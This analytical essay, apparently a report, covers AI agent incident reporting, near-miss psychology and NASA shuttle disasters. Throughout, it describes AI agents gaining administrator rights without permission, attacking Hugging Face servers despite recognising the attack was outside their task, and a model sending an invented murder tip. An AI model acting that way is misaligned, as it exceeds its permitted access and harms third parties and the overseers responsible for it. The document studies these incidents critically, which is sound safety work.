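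Injury thresholds also limit the number of reports. If customers ran 100 million coding tasks a year and GPT-6 Astra misbehaved at the low rate seen in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work, a duty to report every serious flag would produce about 63,000 reports a year. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people already have many automated alerts to sort through. Eurasia Review says small research teams may not be able to afford the expertise and protected logs that careful reporting requires.

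Penalties are another reason for a narrow rule. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because people hesitate to describe a near miss to an agency that can fine them. A legislature could reasonably punish companies for hiding deaths and let them report harmless failures confidentially, as aviation does.

These are good reasons for a precise threshold, but it need not be an injury. EU rules for banks and other financial firms use measurable limits, including more than 100,000 affected clients, an outage of over 24 hours or losses above €100,000. Injuries are also harder to confirm than they seem. Researchers needed years of hospital data to detect deaths from ransomware, whereas a developer can confirm within days that a copy of its weights has left its systems.

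### Diseases that countries must always notify

Public health rules already require countries to report some events before they do much damage. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus or human influenza caused by a new subtype, without waiting to see how many people die. For most other events, officials answer four questions: is it serious, is it unusual, could it spread internationally, and is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade? They must notify the WHO if at least two answers are yes.

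The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the smallpox rule requires notification before harm spreads but after someone is already ill. The rule for new influenza strains is a closer precedent, since a laboratory-confirmed infection must be reported even if the person has no symptoms.

Such a list works because the events on it are rare, potentially disastrous and possible to confirm. Suppose one report costs $100,000 to prepare and review, and early warning would reduce a $10 billion loss by a tenth. The report is worth making if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 10,000. At that price, the 63,000 reports of flagged coding tasks would cost about $6.3 billion a year. This supports requiring reports for a few named events, but not for every broken limit.

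Stolen weights would fit on such a list. Loss of control fits less well, because no laboratory test confirms it and companies can dispute what the term means. A law could instead name facts that investigators can check, such as an agent gaining administrator rights without permission or continuing to run after an order to stop. Companies would still have to notice these events before they could report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

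OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights over the company's package store on 26 June, and a security alert reached staff the next day. If obtaining such rights had been on the list of reportable events and staff had understood the alert, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 30 June, nine days before the first recorded action against Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

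## How people and organisations misread harmless failures

A reporting rule can ensure that the right people learn about an incident, but they still have to decide what it means. Experiments suggest that people often feel safer after a failure that did no damage. The history of the space shuttle shows that a capable organisation can make the same mistake for years.

### What people learn from a near miss

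In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Ratings were about the same after a near miss as after a success, but differed significantly after a failure.

In a second set of experiments, participants saw data on past failures and made daily decisions about a vehicle whose wheels could suffer damage. Those who also read a final paragraph about a near miss chose riskier options than the others. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants were sensibly updating their estimates. They concluded that the same probability of failure now felt less threatening to the participants, who hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of it.

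*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested the effect in three other settings: a household facing a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this. The pattern held for groups with different amounts of real expertise. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) likewise reports that both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions after a near miss involving a flood or hurricane.

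Telling people that only luck prevented a disaster may remove false reassurance without making them more careful than they were to begin with. According to Sandman (2014), a consultant on risk communication, people who hear this are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear nothing. A later hurricane experiment is consistent with his view. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people took less protective action after learning of a harmless near miss than after learning of one with obvious damage, or of none. The harmless near miss had made them more optimistic.

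Evidence from real storms is weaker. In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Dillon-Merrill describes a study of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, after which the storm went elsewhere. That experience played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached. The study tested a slightly different question, whether a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning, but it is a reason not to assume that effects found in the laboratory are as large outside it.

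### When it is reasonable to feel safer

Sandman also points out that some reassurance is rational. A safety engineer may know from long records how often a certain kind of near miss turns into an accident. Someone without those records learns a little about that rate each time a near miss doesn't become an accident.

Suppose somebody has no idea how often a near miss of this kind becomes an accident and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n independent near misses without an accident, they should put the chance of an accident next time at 1/(n + 2). Ten harmless events therefore lower their estimate from one in two to one in 12. But an engineer who already knows that the rate is one in 100 should not change that estimate after the same ten events.

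Nobody has long records of break-outs by AI agents, so it isn't irrational to feel somewhat safer after several harmless ones. But one in 12 is a poor safety record, and even that figure assumes the next break-out will resemble the earlier ones.

### Two accurate reports of one incident

The experiments suggest that the wording of an AI incident report could affect how much its readers spend on precautions. Both of these accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion are accurate:

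- Hugging Face detected the intruders and cut them off. It found no tampering with the models, datasets or software it offers to the public.
- Agents ran commands on 41 production servers before Hugging Face cut them off. They aren't known to have tried to alter public files, so the incident didn't test the checks on those files.

A manager who read only the first account might reasonably leave those checks alone, while one who read the second might test them. The experiments used storms and space missions, so extending their findings to AI reports is an inference, though a plausible one.

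Always choosing the more alarming account of an incident would also mislead readers. The report should say plainly whether a barrier stopped the agent, the agent never tried to cross it, or nobody happened to be in harm's way.

### Challenger and Columbia

Organisations can misread harmless failures repeatedly, and each misreading makes the next one easier. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation breaks one of its own safety standards, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions its members see the breach as normal.

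Challenger's booster rockets had rubber O-rings sealing the joints between segments. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the rings, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights returned with worse damage, NASA and its contractor extended the range they considered acceptable, each time with a longer record of safe returns to support the decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that staff at both organisations had mostly followed procedure and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe.

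On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, argued against launching the next morning, when freezing weather was forecast. By then, people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe, though the burden of proof should have fallen on those who wanted to fly. The engineers lost the argument. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

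The participants missed a warning in the record of harmless flights. When they discussed the cold, they compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged O-rings and saw no clear pattern, because damage had also occurred in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included the flights without damage as well. It found O-ring damage on three of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of at least 66°F (19°C) and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below.

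NASA repeated the mistake with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. The design required that no debris hit the shuttle, but investigators later found photographs of foam coming loose on 65 of the 79 flights with usable images. Shuttles kept returning with damage that technicians could repair, so managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying. Two flights later, in January 2003, foam broke a hole in Columbia's left wing. Hot gas entered the hole as the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven people aboard died.

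The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, objected to this reasoning in an appendix to its report. He compared a safe flight with damaged seals to surviving Russian roulette, which doesn't make the next round any safer. NASA had also claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the ring's radius. Feynman answered that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was meant to carry, the bridge has no safety factor. The rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that the engineers didn't understand the joint.

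Even if his objection is right, a clean record is some evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last showed with 95 per cent confidence that the loss rate was below about 12 per cent. But some NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000, and 24 flights were far too few to support that figure. Over the whole programme, two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in the loss of the shuttle.

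### Whether AI developers are drifting

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are exposed to the same process. They name four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps safety information from decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They find all four in AI development, where companies race each other, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety and write the rules meant to restrain them.

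Much of this argument is by analogy. The paper's three main cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, all ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them well. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If drift occurs in every industry, it is probably present at AI companies too, but then its presence alone is little evidence of whether a disaster is coming.

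Barkett and colleagues' evidence about AI comes from safety researchers' resignations, revised company policies and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident. They admit that this evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They add that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

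The events before the Hugging Face attack offer somewhat better evidence. OpenAI kept the evaluation going after an alert in June and restarted it in July. Its executives had reportedly put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring. This looks like production pressure, and it resembles Texas City, where there were warnings that managers never investigated.

Normalisation would mean that staff knew agents were crossing their limits and came to accept it because earlier cases had done no harm. But the people in charge in July hadn't understood what the agents were doing, which points to confusion more than acceptance. An OpenAI employee also said that the company always tried to patch the holes agents had used.

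Barkett and colleagues propose a test that could show whether companies are learning or drifting. Companies that are learning would be expected to change their safety policies after new evidence about risk, and companies that are drifting to loosen them after a competitor's move. Researchers could check this against the published versions of each policy, but Barkett and colleagues leave that work to others.

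### The opposite mistake

People who take near misses seriously can also read too much into them. Sandman warns safety professionals against believing that a long run of near misses means an accident is "overdue". If the events are independent, the earlier harmless outcomes don't make the next event more dangerous. The run is a warning only if it shows that such events are more common, or closer to disaster, than people thought.

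Harmless errors are also common in some safe activities. Peter Madsen, who led the study of airlines' near misses, told Newswise that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of commercial flights. A newspaper that reported each of these errors would make flying seem much more dangerous than it is.

The newsletter AI Central compares coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, where rare and dramatic events get the attention and nobody reports how often things go right. One of its examples is an Anthropic model that sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website during a test. A spam filter caught the tip, and a person would have had to review it before any investigator saw it. In another case, a 16-year-old with no climbing experience followed a made-up route from Claude down a mountain near Vancouver. Rescuers took three hours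 to get him off the mountain.

AI Central is right that the public has no base rate, but it plays down two different cases in the same way. In Philadelphia, a barrier stopped the tip, and a second barrier stood behind it. The hiker had already acted on false directions on dangerous ground by the time rescuers reached him at the base of a cliff. His case came much closer to a death, even though a more cautious hiker would have carried a map.

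The missing base rate doesn't clearly favour either side, because the number of incidents is as uncertain as the number of uses. If people gave agents a billion tasks in a period with 59 known incidents, the rate would be about one in 17 million. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. With 20,000 incidents in the same billion tasks, the rate would be one in 50,000. Some of those cases came from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the higher rate would exaggerate the problem in ordinary use.

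### Human-like language

Higgins objects to the word "rogue". He argues that it implies an independent decision to do something forbidden, whereas OpenAI's agents were collecting data and apparently had no instruction against hacking. He says that calling them rogue shifts the blame from the company to its software, and that OpenAI could simply have prohibited hacking.

He is right that the company remains responsible. Clear instructions also help a great deal, as AISI found with GPT-6 Astra, but they didn't prevent every simulated attack. Many of the agents at Hugging Face went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. A company can be at fault for software it doesn't fully control, as Platformer wrote in July in response to similar complaints.

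Human-like words can also make a model seem safer than it is. When Anthropic reran the moment at which its research model "realised" its mistake and stopped, the model rarely stopped. Readers who learn only about the original run may credit the model with something like a conscience. How often a model stops is more informative than whether it is called "rogue" or "restrained".

### Whether developers gain from alarm

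Some critics suspect that frightening incidents are good for business. One social media user called the Hugging Face attack "basically a marketing pitch", because a model too powerful to contain might impress investors. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls this ridiculous. OpenAI's models had attacked one of its partners, the company had failed to notice for days, and the police were involved. Hugging Face also announced the attack first, without knowing who was responsible, which would be strange for a publicity stunt.

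More plausibly, OpenAI didn't want the incident but could benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' ability. Platformer's columnist doubts that any such benefit outweighs the damage of owning a model that might attack other companies. The consequences partly support him. AI Central lists a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a Senate bill on AI agents, all within a short period.

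AI Central still questions the companies' motives, since their executives have been among the most vocal in warning about AI. It also reports that a political fund backed by an OpenAI co-founder raised $140 million to support legislation friendly to the industry. Companies can therefore gain from seeming powerful and from seeming safe, which is a reason to rely on outside tests for claims about what a model can do. A company's admission that nobody was watching the agents is easier to believe, because it does much less for the company's image.

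### What reaches the public

An incident enters the public record only if someone notices it and decides to disclose it. Two cases from 2026 show that either step can take a long time.

| Case | Time until the developer noticed | Time from noticing to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Australian statistics portal (OpenAI) | Nearly 8 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 2 to 3 months | 9 days |

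AI Central reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government. The four weeks in the table assume that this count began when the agent reached the portal. Anthropic's model sent the tip in July, and the company discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Philadelphia officials criticised a two-month gap, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened the Australian delay considerably. It could have shortened the Philadelphia delay by only a few days, so Anthropic needed better monitoring more than faster reporting.

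The spam filter in Philadelphia also kept the police from seeing the tip, so they couldn't have reported the incident themselves. The better a victim's barriers work, the more the public record may depend on the developer to report incidents.

According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), Manifold Security's ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents as of 30 October, all from between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. As an AI security company, Manifold may benefit if customers worry about agents. Another compiler could also count differently, and Bouke's stricter audit had 22 incidents.

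If the median delay is roughly right, the most recent months will always seem to have had fewer incidents than they did. On 30 October, the public would not yet have heard of at least half the incidents that began after 21 August. The true delay is probably longer, because the ledger can't include incidents that companies haven't yet disclosed.

Companies may also disclose some kinds of incident more readily than others. Suppose barriers prevent harm in half of all near misses and luck alone prevents it in the other half. If companies publish 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second, barriers will appear to have worked in 75 per cent of published cases. The bias could run the other way if journalists pursue the most frightening stories. Readers can't tell which bias is present unless the reports give root causes.

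### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Managers can help people recognise near misses. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with MBA students and NASA managers and contractors. Participants examined near misses more critically after subtle prompts about accountability, the project's significance or the need to avoid risk. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research at NASA in which staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed a project's significance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

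These studies measured whether people recognised near misses, not whether they had fewer accidents afterwards. Stressing the significance of the work may also help less at an AI company, where many employees already believe that their work will change the world and may feel hurried as a result. Barkett and colleagues recommend stronger measures, including written answers to every safety objection and a safety team that managers under pressure to ship can't overrule. They base these recommendations on past disasters, not on trials at AI companies.

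### Deciding beforehand

A company can also decide what it will do about an incident before one happens, when it has no release date to protect and no frightening headline to answer. A short list might look like this:

| Event | Response fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| A barrier blocks an agent's attempt | Record it and carry on |
| An agent reaches the internet from a test meant to be offline | Stop the test and warn anyone the agent contacted |
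| An agent gains administrator rights without permission | Stop all runs in which the model can use tools until investigators know how it happened |
| An agent keeps running after an order to stop | Shut down every version of the model and inform the government |

The first row guards against overreaction by committing the company not to halt work over an attempt that a barrier stopped. The third row would have stopped OpenAI's evaluation on 27 June, when on-call staff had to judge an unclear alert for themselves. No list covers every failure, so someone still has to watch for unlisted ones.

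OpenAI had made one such commitment before the Hugging Face attack. According to Platformer, the company promised in its safety framework to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model has critical abilities if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Some safety experts thought the attack met this description. OpenAI told reporters it was conducting a thorough review. One intrusion may not show that a model can exploit "many" systems, and the framework left that judgement to OpenAI, which would have to halt its own work if it decided the model met the definition.

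NASA had a rule of this kind for the O-rings. In the summer of 1985, after a flight returned with serious erosion, the manager of the booster project formally barred further launches until engineers resolved the problem. He also had the authority to waive the rule, and did so for every flight from then through Challenger's last.
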